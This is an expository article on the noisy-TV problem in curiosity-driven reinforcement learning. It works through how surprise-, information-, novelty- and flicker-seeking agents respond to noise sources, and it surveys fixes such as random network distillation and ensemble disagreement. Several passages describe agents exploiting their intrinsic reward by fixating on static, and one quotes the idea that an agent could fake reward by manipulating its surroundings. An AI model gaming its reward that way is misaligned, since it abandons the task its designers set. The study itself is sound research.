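# Fixation on noise as a test of whether an agent's goal concerns its own beliefs

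## Agents that get stuck on noise, and three kinds of goal

The noisy-TV problem is a common failure of artificial agents that explore by curiosity. Such an agent receives reward, a number that its learning algorithm tries to maximize, whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. In most surroundings this drives the agent towards new places, since it soon learns to predict the old ones. But it can never learn to predict something random, such as the next frame of static on a television, so it keeps receiving reward for watching the static and may stay in front of it indefinitely.

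A noise source is anything in the environment whose output the agent cannot predict however much data it collects. Fixation means staying at a noise source long after the agent has stopped learning from it, and neglecting other things it could do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, have mostly treated fixation as a defect to repair. It might also be evidence that an unfamiliar agent's goal concerns its own uncertainty and has little to do with the state of the world. No established test for this exists, although researchers have published most of the parts that one would need.

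### The television in the maze

The television began as a thought experiment, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had run curious agents in dozens of video games and simulations without seeing the problem, so they designed an environment to produce it.

They started with a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and had four actions: move forward, look 15 degrees left, look 15 degrees right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from. When the researchers added a curiosity bonus, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

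The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The bonus that had helped the agent solve the maze now hindered it. They wrote that learning slowed "drastically", but they show the effect only as a plotted learning curve and give no number. With enough training, some agents still learned to collect the goal reward consistently. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that an agent could leave the television only when its surroundings somehow seemed more interesting than the next thing on the screen. Popular accounts often omit that agents could get away. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) wrote in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever, which overstates what the experiment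 found.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) gives firmer numbers, from a trap that nobody set deliberately. The researchers placed agents in randomly generated mazes with a standard set of nine actions, one of which fired a gadget at the walls. They gave no task reward and measured how much floor each agent covered. The agent with a prediction-error bonus scored 72, while the same learning algorithm with no reward of any kind scored 191. Recordings showed the curious agent repeatedly firing at the walls. Removing the gadget hardly helped, with scores of 87 and 217. The researchers suspected that the curious agent now lingered near richly textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most.

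The marks on the wall were not strictly random. Savinov and Lillicrap note that an agent could in theory predict them, but that this seems to require more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. To such an agent, they were as unpredictable as static. Burda and colleagues note more generally that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or a hidden part of the environment can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness.

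A more recent experiment, in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), shows how little an agent can learn when it fixates on noise. The grid world has 900 cells, of which 450 show a pattern that never changes. Noisy cells show 200 fresh random bits at every visit. The best possible prediction for those cells is one half for each bit, which leaves an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought prediction errors had a model whose average error on the learnable cells was 7.11, about the same as the best possible error on the noisy ones. For an agent that wandered at random, the average error on the learnable cells fell to 2.35.

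### A reward for being wrong

An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Some of that reward comes from the task, like the 1 at the end of the maze. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes itself, from its own history or its model of the environment. Designers often multiply the intrinsic reward by a weight and add it to the task reward.

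The intrinsic reward in the maze goes back to Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. At each step a neural network, written $\phi$, compresses the current image $s_t$ into a short list of numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, takes these features together with the chosen action and predicts the features of the next image. The agent acts, the next image arrives, and the reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

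$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale. The forward model learns from the same experience, so a corridor the agent has walked many times soon yields almost no reward. The agent can then get more reward by going elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues write the reward in a more general form, as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Squared error is the special case in which the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width. Surprisal makes it easy to calculate the reward from noise. Suppose that the remote control picks one of eight channels with equal chance. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press gives a reward of $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits, however many times the agent has pressed before. For a step down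 a familiar corridor, which the model predicts with near certainty, the reward is close to zero. In general, the expected reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that knowing all the programmes by heart does not help, because the agent still cannot tell which one comes next.

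Pathak and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They describe an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze and stays curious about them forever because it can't predict where each leaf will go. To prevent this, they trained the features $\phi$ on a side task, which was to work out from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with that task, so the training doesn't push the features to record them. This worked against noise the agent couldn't influence. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, it still learned to reach its goal, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. A television with a remote control is different, because a change of picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so features trained to reveal the action will tend to record it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps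 with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) identifies this dependence on the agent's own action as the method's weak point.

The worry is much older than the maze. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) starts from his earlier proposal to reward a controller whenever its world model's expectations and reality disagree. He had reasoned that as the model improved, the controller would grow "bored" with familiar situations and turn to others. But the 1991 paper points out that in an environment with real randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, and will collect reward there even though the model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead, the first of a long line of remedies that now includes random network distillation. *Simple Algorithmic Principles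 of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent sitting before a screen of white noise, which is highly unpredictable but of no interest.

Later writers describe the flaw in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment or the sensors and remains however much data the agent collects. An agent in an unexplored room has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty, while one that knows the eight channels and their odds has only aleatoric uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the noisy-TV problem as a failure to tell the two apart. Both kinds contribute to prediction error, which is a single number.

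### Beliefs about what the agent cannot see

An agent in a maze sees the room in front of it but not the one behind the wall. This is an example of partial observability, where the environment has a true state and the agent receives only observations that depend on that state, often with some error. To act sensibly, the agent has to keep track of what the state might be. Its belief state is its probability distribution over what it cannot see or does not know, given its history.

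Take an agent outside a closed door, with a television behind it that is either on or off. The agent begins with a probability of 0.5 that the set is on. It looks at the gap under the door and sees a glow. Suppose that a glow appears 90% of the time when the set is on, and 30% of the time when it is off, because of a window in the room. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the set is on becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

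If a second, independent look also shows a glow, the same calculation starting from 0.75 gives 0.9. The belief state has changed, but nothing in the room has, including whether the set is on.

A belief state can also cover how the environment works, such as the odds of each channel. Few curious agents compute a belief state explicitly. The closest thing to one in Burda and colleagues' agents is the forward model, whose predictions reflect what the agent has learned to expect.

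### Three agents in front of one screen

A goal can depend on states, observations or beliefs, which are treated here as distinct. A goal here is a way of scoring outcomes, and an agent has that goal if its behaviour tends to raise the score. Saying that an agent "wants" something means only that it has a goal in this sense.

Whether a *world-state goal* is met depends on how the world is, regardless of what the agent sees or believes. For example, an agent might want a television to be on. If the television turns itself off every few seconds, and each press of the remote turns it back on to a random channel, the agent stays within reach and keeps pressing.

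An *observation-based goal* depends on what reaches the agent's sensors, whatever causes it. For example, the agent's score might go up with every sharp change of brightness in its camera image. Nothing else in the maze flickers as much as a television jumping between channels, so this agent also stays and presses the button.

A *belief-directed goal* depends on the agent's own belief state or on changes in it. Examples are wanting to be surprised and wanting to become more certain. Only the agent that wants to be surprised has a lasting reason to stay at the screen, because every press brings a picture it could not predict.

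The three definitions give different results when the situation changes slightly. If a blanket covers the screen, the agent that wants the television on still has what it wants. If a recording of the flicker is fed straight into the camera, the agent that likes flicker is satisfied even with the television off. If the television and the picture stay the same but the agents know the order of the channels in advance, only the surprise-seeker loses its reason to stay. An image that scored 3 bits when it was one of eight possibilities scores nothing when the agent knew it was coming.

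This last case also shows that the prediction-error reward is belief-directed. The agent computes the reward from an incoming image, but the same image can earn different rewards depending on what the model predicted. By convention, "the world" in these definitions means what lies outside the agent's own sensing and reasoning, so it excludes the agent's beliefs even though they are physical states of its hardware.

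### From the behaviour back to the goal

Burda and colleagues had written the reward themselves, so they could work forwards from it to explain why their agents stayed at the television. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine, a comparison that is easy to accept when one already knows what the agent is rewarded for.

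A diagnostic has to infer an unstated goal from a record of what the agent did. This is harder than predicting behavior from a known goal, because several goals can produce the same record. Suppose an observer thinks the three goals above are equally likely, and calculates that each would keep the agent at the screen with a probability of 0.9. If the agent stays, Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by 0.9, and after rescaling each is still one third. The observation is evidence against other goals, such as reaching the ninth room, which would have taken the agent away from the television. But it doesn't distinguish the agent that seeks surprise from the one that likes flicker or the one that wants the television on.

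So the value of fixation as evidence depends on how much less likely it would be under the rival goals, and on whether an experimenter can arrange the noise, the screen and the agent's knowledge so that those goals would lead to different behavior. If an agent with unknown goals fixates on noise under such conditions, does its goal concern its own uncertainty or the world?

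## What each goal predicts when an agent meets a noise source

If a noise source is simple enough, we can calculate how long an agent with each goal would keep watching it. Suppose a screen shows a new coin flip at every step. The coin is fair, but the agent doesn't know this. It starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias $\theta$, the probability of heads. At any time it can leave for an activity worth 0.05 per step, in the same units as its reward at the screen.

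By Bayes' rule, after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the agent expects heads on the next flip with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. That is 1/2 before the first flip, 2/3 after a single head, and close to 1/2 after many flips of a fair coin. The amounts are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.

### Surprise and information gain

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent gave to the result of flip $t$ before seeing it. An agent that seeks surprise receives

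$$r_t = -\ln p_t$$

The first flip gives a reward of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ whichever side comes up. If it is heads, a second head would give 0.405 and a tail 1.099, which average 0.752 for a fair coin. As the flips accumulate, the forecast settles near 1/2 and the average reward settles at 0.693. The average can't fall below that, because no forecast of a fair coin does better than even odds. The screen's average reward therefore stays almost fourteen times as high as the alternative's, and the agent never leaves.

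An agent that seeks information receives reward for becoming more certain about the bias:

$$r_t = H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the agent's belief about $\theta$ after $t$ flips. $H$ is entropy, which is high for a belief spread over many values and low for a concentrated one. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule turns the flat density over $\theta$ into the density $2\theta$, which favours high values. The flat density has an entropy of 0, and the new one has an entropy of

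$$-\int_0^1 2\theta \ln(2\theta)\, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2} - \ln 2 = -0.193$$

The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, but the reward depends only on the difference in entropy. If the first flip is a head, the reward is 0.193, and by symmetry it is the same for a tail.

Information gain can also mean the distance from the old belief to the new one, which is never negative. The two measures can differ for a single observation. If evidence takes an agent from 90% sure of something to 50%, its beliefs have moved by 0.51 nats, but it has lost 0.37 nats of certainty. The two measures are equal on average over everything the agent expects to see. Aslanides (2016) derives this step by step in *AIXIJS*.

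An agent deciding whether to stay has to compare expected rewards. The surprise it expects from the next flip has two parts, the expected information gain (epistemic) and the randomness that would remain even if it knew the bias exactly (aleatoric). After equal numbers of heads and tails, they add up as follows.

| Flips seen | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | Remaining randomness |
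|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.110 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.076 | 0.617 |
| 6 | 0.693 | 0.059 | 0.635 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.048 | 0.646 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.688 |

After eight flips, the expected gain is below the 0.05 that the alternative offers, so the information-seeking agent leaves. The mix of heads and tails makes little difference; eight heads in a row would also bring the expected gain below 0.05, to 0.042.

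For a balanced record, the expected gain is roughly $1/(2(n+2))$, so when the agent leaves depends on what else is available. If the alternative were worth 0.005 per step, the agent would stay for about 98 flips. With nothing else worth doing, it would have no reason to leave, since each flip still teaches it a little. The surprise-seeking agent stays for good if the alternative is worth less than 0.693 per step.

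### Why information runs out and surprise doesn't

Call the negative of the entropy the agent's certainty, $C_t = -H(b_t)$. The information-seeking agent's reward is then $C_t - C_{t-1}$, and when the rewards are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$(C_1 - C_0) + (C_2 - C_1) + \dots + (C_n - C_{n-1}) = C_n - C_0$$

This sum telescopes, so the total depends only on how certain the agent was at the start and how certain it is now. If the agent is choosing between finitely many hypotheses, its entropy can't fall below zero, so its total reward can't exceed the entropy of its prior. For example, an agent that knows the coin is either fair or two-headed, and thinks both equally likely, has a prior entropy of 0.693 nats. It can't gain more than that however long it watches, while the surprise-seeking agent gains that much on average from a single flip.

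If the bias can take any value between 0 and 1, total information gain has no such ceiling, because the agent could always learn another decimal place. But each decimal place takes more flips than the last. The width of the agent's belief shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of flips, so its total information gain grows only like half the logarithm of $n$. The total is about 1.6 nats after 100 balanced flips and about 3.9 after 10,000, while the surprise-seeking agent collects about 69 and 6,931 nats of surprise.

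Surprise doesn't telescope this way because it isn't a change in the agent's beliefs. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, no flip changes its belief about the bias, but each flip still gives a reward of 0.693 nats, just as every press of the remote control gave 3 bits.

The argument depends on what the agent believes it can learn. If it believed that someone occasionally swapped the coin, it would always expect a new bias to discover, and its expected information gain would never fall to zero. The argument also assumes that the agent calculates its beliefs exactly, whereas practical curious agents only approximate information gain.

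### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent is a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power. It assigns a weight to each environment in a large class of possible environments, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and forecasts using the weighted average of their predictions.

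Two versions of this agent differ only in their reward, which is $-\ln p_t$ for the first, as at the coin, and $-p_t$ for the second. The second reward also favours improbable observations but can't exceed zero. It is −0.5 per coin flip, compared with −1 for an observation the agent was sure of. Both agents are entropy-seeking because they go wherever their own forecasts are most uncertain.

Seeking expected surprise is a sensible way to explore a deterministic world. If every possible environment fixes what happens next, the agent's forecast is uncertain only because it doesn't know which environment it is in. The "remaining randomness" column of the coin table would then contain only zeros, and expected surprise would equal expected information gain. Leike (2016) makes the same point in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and adds that in random environments noise distracts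 the entropy-seeking agent from working out which environment it is in.

Orseau described the same defect to Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). The 2011 agent can mistake noise for information and "get addicted to it", staring at a detuned television forever. Orseau considered the main attraction of seeking knowledge to be that an agent can't fake it. An agent can fake a reward by manipulating its surroundings, but it already knows any information it would plant there. A noise source weakens this advantage because it still lets the entropy-seeking agent deceive itself.

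In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain. They showed that the resulting agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it doesn't take. Orseau expected the agent to leave any one source after a while, explore elsewhere, and perhaps come back later.

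Aslanides implemented these agents and compared them on a 10-by-10 grid. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", he put a noise source next to the starting tile. It produced random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed there and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent ignored the noise and explored the grid. Aslanides designed the trap to catch the entropy-seeking agents, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often such traps occur.

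A second experiment had no deliberate trap. One tile held a dispenser that gave something out with a probability of 0.75 at each step, and everything else was predictable. In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its output was the only thing they couldn't predict, with surprise averaging 0.562 nats per step. The entropy-seeking agents stayed on it. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn, so it rated all actions equally and moved at random. After 200 steps it had visited 77% of the reachable tiles on average, compared with about 66% for the two entropy-seeking agents.

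In another version, the agents were uncertain about each tile separately, with the same uniform prior they had for the coin. The information-seeking agent now explored 99% of the grid, compared with 87% for the agent rewarded with $-p_t$ and 73% for the one rewarded with $-\ln p_t$. The last agent may have explored less partly because the planning software must be given the largest reward an agent could receive. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that information gain has a maximum when there are finitely many hypotheses, but surprise, $-\ln p_t$, grows without limit as events become less probable, so they had to choose an arbitrary maximum for it.

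The dispenser was also the only source of task reward. In the first version, the two entropy-seeking agents collected more task reward on average than an agent whose goal was to collect it. Aslanides could not explain this. Giving the reward-seeking agent a larger planning budget made little difference, and he thought a software error unlikely. An observer who saw only the scores would probably have mistaken the entropy-seeking agents for the reward-seekers. Staying at a noise source is weak evidence about an agent's goal if the same place also offers something else.

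### Other goals at the same screen

The table gives the predictions for the coin under four other goals. In it, $N_t$ is the number of times the agent has seen the picture now on the screen, including this time, and $R(s_t)$ is a score for the state of the world.

| Goal | Reward at each flip | Average reward after $n$ flips | When the agent leaves for 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | $-\ln p_t$ | 0.693 | Never |
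| Information gain | $H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$ | About $1/(2(n+2))$ | After about 8 flips |
| Novelty | $1/\sqrt{N_t}$ | About $\sqrt{2/n}$ | After about 800 flips |
| Varied input | 1 if the picture changes, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | Never |
| Less surprise | $\ln p_t$ | −0.693 | At once |
| A state of the world unrelated to the screen | $R(s_t)$ | 0 | At once |

A novelty goal rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. The reward is commonly calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has seen the state. The coin produces only two pictures, so after 800 flips the agent has seen each about 400 times and the reward has fallen to 0.05. The noisy cells in *Curiosity-Critic* showed 200 random bits, which allows about $10^{60}$ different patterns. The agent would practically never see the same pattern twice, so every visit would earn the full reward of 1. Lidayan,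 Dennis and Russell (2024) call this the "infinite TV problem" in *BAMDP Shaping*, after a television with endless unique channels that are all useless. A novelty goal therefore predicts that the agent will eventually leave the coin, after a long visit, but will fixate permanently on the random bits.

The figure of 800 flips also depends on the arbitrary scale of the novelty reward. If that reward were half as large, the agent would leave after about 200 flips. A more reliable sign of an agent's goal is how the length of its stay changes with the value of the alternative. When that value falls by half, from 0.05 to 0.025, the information-seeking agent stays for about 18 flips, roughly twice as long, and the novelty-seeking agent stays four times as long. The surprise-seeking agent never leaves at either value.

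Wanting varied input is an observation-based goal. A fair coin flip changes what the agent sees half the time, so an agent with this goal receives an average reward of 0.5 per flip and, like the surprise-seeking agent, never leaves.

An agent with a world-state goal that doesn't involve the screen gains nothing from the flips unless they provide information that helps it reach that goal. But an agent that has to keep the screen on, like the one with the remote, also never leaves.

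An agent that minimizes surprise also has a belief-directed goal, since its reward depends on its own forecasts. At the fair coin, it loses 0.693 nats per flip on average and leaves immediately. If a second screen shows heads every time and the agent starts with the same uniform prior, it loses 0.693 nats on the first flip, 0.405 on the second and 0.288 on the third. After 100 flips it has lost only 4.6 nats, compared with about 69 at the fair coin. Lidayan and colleagues cite work by Rhinehart and colleagues on agents of this kind, which may sit in front of a blank wall forever.

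Designers have good reason to use such a goal, because unpredictable situations are often dangerous, as when a driverless car is close to an erratic driver. But Lidayan and colleagues point out that if the penalty covers everything a driverless taxi sees, the taxi will detour around Times Square to avoid the unpredictable adverts.

The blank wall also distinguishes minimizing surprise from seeking knowledge, two goals that are easily confused. Orseau mentioned to Muehlhauser that if seeking knowledge meant becoming able to predict all one's future observations, an agent could succeed by jumping into a trap where nothing ever changes. An agent that minimizes surprise might well jump in, but the information-seeking agent gives the trap no value because there is nothing to learn inside it.

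Of the three goals in the table that clearly concern the agent's own beliefs, only the desire for surprise predicts fixation on the coin. An agent that leaves a noise source may therefore still have a goal that concerns its own uncertainty.

### Belief-directed rewards that leave no trace

Some rewards for an agent's beliefs have no effect on what it is best for the agent to do. Lidayan and colleagues prove this by extending an older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent's learning. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the discounted change in a potential, a score that the designer attaches to each state. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential $\phi$ depend on the agent's whole history $h_t$, so it can measure what the agent has learned:

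$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over $k$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards telescopes to $\gamma^k\phi(h_k) - \phi(h_0)$. As $k$ grows, the first term vanishes, leaving $-\phi(h_0)$, which the agent can't influence. This adds the same amount to every policy's total, so the best policy stays the same. The theorem's converse is that any extra reward without this form changes the optimal behaviour in at least one environment.

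In the example of the coin that is either fair or two-headed, let the potential be the agent's certainty, which starts at −0.693, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the agent watches one flip and sees a tail, it knows that the coin is fair, so its certainty rises to 0 and it receives a reward of 0.693, then nothing after that. If it never looks at the screen, its certainty stays at −0.693 and it receives $-0.9 \times 0.693 + 0.693 = 0.069$ at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $0.069/(1-0.9)$, which is also 0.693. Although the reward depends entirely on the agent's beliefs, it gives the agent no reason to look.

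The theorem has several conditions:

- The discount factor in the extra reward has to be the same one that the agent uses to weigh its future.
- The agent has to plan over an unlimited future, or else the designer must set the potential to zero at the last step. Otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^k\phi(h_k)$ still matters. Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent planning $k$ steps ahead can lose up to $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ of task reward over those steps, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest size of 0.693, the limit is 1.25 for ten steps and 0.00006 for a thousand.
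- The agent must not treat the extra reward as evidence about its environment.
- The potential must not grow so fast that discounting fails to shrink the leftover term. Without this condition, one could pass off any reward, including surprise, as a change in its own running total.

The result concerns optimal agents that take their own future learning into account when they plan.

Information gain comes close to meeting these conditions. Lidayan and colleagues note that it has the required form when $\gamma = 1$. But without discounting, the agent's final certainty stays in the total reward, so the agent still has a reason to learn. With discounting, ordinary information gain equals the potential-based reward plus $(1-\gamma)\phi(h_t)$. When the potential is certainty, this extra term is a small penalty at every step for still being uncertain, so the agent gets more reward by learning early.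 With the coin that is either two-headed or fair, ordinary information gain gives a reward of 0.693 for seeing a tail and nothing for staying away.

Prediction error is further from the required form, and Lidayan and colleagues show the effect in a row of eight states. The agent starts at one end, and the only task reward is at the other. Two states near the start have an action called "watch TV" that moves the agent at random between them, so the agent's model can never predict the outcome correctly more than half the time. When the weight on the prediction-error bonus was high enough, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and collected almost no task reward.

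If an agent's goal combines a task with a reward that meets the conditions, its optimal behaviour is the same as if it had the task alone, so no arrangement of noise sources and alternatives could reveal whether the reward is present. If the agent has only the reward, every policy is equally good and its behaviour is arbitrary. One could argue that no agent has such a goal, if having a goal means behaving in ways that tend to raise a score, because nothing the agent does changes the total. This view is more useful for inferring goals from behaviour, and it limits the test to belief-directed goals that make some actions better than others.

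An agent that is still learning may behave in ways that an optimal one wouldn't. Lidayan and colleagues trained a system to choose between two levers, one that gave a reward 10% of the time and another that did so 90% of the time, with ten pulls in each game. They added a bonus derived from a potential, which was the number of times the system had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. The system learned a good strategy faster than it did without the bonus, and still ended up with the best one. When they used the count itself as the bonus, the system settled on a worse strategy and kept pulling the first lever to give a reward, even when it was the bad one.

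## Fixes for noise fixation, and what they leave in place

An agent that calculates information gain exactly leaves a noise source once it has little left to learn there. An agent with a camera and a large neural network can't do that calculation, because it would need a probability for every possible setting of the network. Researchers have instead proposed rewards that are easier to compute and meant to be unaffected by noise. All of them fail under some conditions, so an agent's response to noise depends partly on its goal and partly on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

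Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The noise is the randomness of the outcome. The bias is how far off the model's predictions are on average, for example because the model is too simple. The variance is how much the prediction depends on the particular data the model learned from, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a model predicts a fair coin by averaging the flips it has seen, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The noise is 0.25, the bias is zero, and the variance is $0.25/n$ after $n$ flips. The expected error is 0.275 after 10 flips and 0.2525 after 100. A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error.

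### Noise that is present and noise that the agent triggers

Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button. The second kind traps more methods.

An agent chooses between actions by comparing their rewards, so noise attracts it only if some actions bring more noise than others. If every camera image contains the same amount of static, each action earns the same extra reward and the agent's choices don't change. A wall of static in one room does change them, but the agent has to find the wall and stay near it. A button that works anywhere brings the reward with a single press, so the agent soon learns the connection. Filtering out whatever the agent can't influence doesn't help, as with the remote control in the maze. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, describe such an agent as fully in control of when the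 picture changes, but not of what appears.

Older tests often missed noise fixation. A common way to make video games less predictable was "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that this randomness doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can't trap itself by seeking it out. They gave their agents an extra action that replaced the game's next frame with a random photograph.

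### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent something to predict that has no randomness in it. A fixed network $f$, whose weights are random and never change, converts each image $x$ into a list of numbers. A trained network $\hat f$ learns to produce the same numbers from the same image, and its error is the reward:

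$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The fixed network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the trained network's error in predicting that answer contains no noise. The designer can also make the trained network as complex as the fixed one, which removes the bias of an overly simple model. The remaining error is mostly on images unlike those the network has trained on. The researchers checked this by training the network on handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the network had seen, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

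The method makes the answer predictable but leaves the image unpredictable. If a television shows eight fixed pictures in random order, the trained network learns all eight and the reward fades, even though the agent never knows which picture comes next. With static, every picture is new, so the reward can last indefinitely.

*Curiosity-Critic* compares two agents with the same reward formula in a grid world, half of which is noisy. One agent computed the reward from its row and column, and the other from the bits on display. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent that used its position spent 47% of its time in the noisy half, while the agent that used the bits spent almost 99%.

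### Does it reward a belief?

Random network distillation may not reward a belief, because the numbers that the trained network has to reproduce describe nothing in the environment. The agent gets almost no reward for a familiar picture, even if it couldn't predict that picture, and a large reward for a picture it has never seen, even if it knew something new was coming. An agent with a novelty goal would behave this way. The goal isn't observation-based either, because the reward for the same picture shrinks each time the agent sees it.

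The error is also arguably a measure of uncertainty. Burda and colleagues noted that it can represent how much an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, would disagree about a function that is zero everywhere. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that in idealized networks of infinite width, the squared error exactly equals the variance of an ensemble. With a specially designed fixed network, the errors also follow the exact Bayesian distribution of the network's predictions.

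The input determines what the uncertainty is about. In these idealized networks, an ensemble's variance depends on which inputs it has trained on, not on the answers it received. If the input is the agent's position, the error tracks how uncertain an ensemble would be about the pattern shown there. That uncertainty falls with repeated visits, even if the pattern is random. If the input is the picture, the error tracks uncertainty about some property of that picture, and each new random picture raises it again. The agent that used its position therefore came close to having a belief-directed goal. The usual version, which uses the picture, is better described as seeking the unfamiliar.

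### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models and rewarded the agent for going where their predictions differed:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert f_i(x_t, a_t) - \bar f(x_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$ for the current image $x_t$ and action $a_t$, and $\bar f$ is the average of the five predictions. Each model starts with different random weights and learns from its own random sample of the agent's experience. In a new place, the models disagree because they have had little data to learn from. At a noise source, they should eventually all predict the average outcome, so they agree even though they are still wrong about individual outcomes.

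With the fair coin, suppose each model averages its own random resample of the $n$ flips. For an even mix of heads and tails, the variance between models is about $0.25/n$, which matches the variance part of the error and falls at the same rate as expected information gain. The method should also help with things that are merely too hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, which could occupy a surprise-seeking robot forever.

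Ensemble disagreement is only partly safe from noise, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues found in 2022. Researchers had long thought it was safe, and *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without task rewards, describes it as not susceptible to the noisy-TV problem, unlike random network distillation. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' small grid worlds, an otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The ensemble still explored well there, while random network distillation did badly. In Mario and Space Invaders, where the noise was random photographs, both methods got stuck. The ensemble did considerably worse in Mario when random pixels replaced the photographs.

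The researchers suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimate becomes unreliable when a trap contains many new states. The models' predictions agree only after enough samples, and more varied images require more samples. Each random image is also the starting point for the next prediction, and models that have not been trained on that image may differ in what they predict will follow it.

### Subtracting the expected noise

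Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method trains one network to predict both the next image and how much the outcome will vary. The reward is the prediction error minus the expected noise:

$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat\mu_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma_{t+1})$$

In this formula, $\hat\mu_{t+1}$ is the predicted image, $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma_{t+1})$ is the sum of the predicted variances of its pixels, and $\eta$ is a weight. The network learns the variance $v$ of each pixel by minimizing $e/v + \lambda \ln v$, where $e$ is the squared error and $\lambda$ is another weight. The first term penalizes confident mistakes, and the second stops the network from predicting unlimited variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = e/\lambda$. At a pure noise source with an average error of $e$, the average reward is then

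$$e - \eta\,\frac{e}{\lambda} = e\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right)$$

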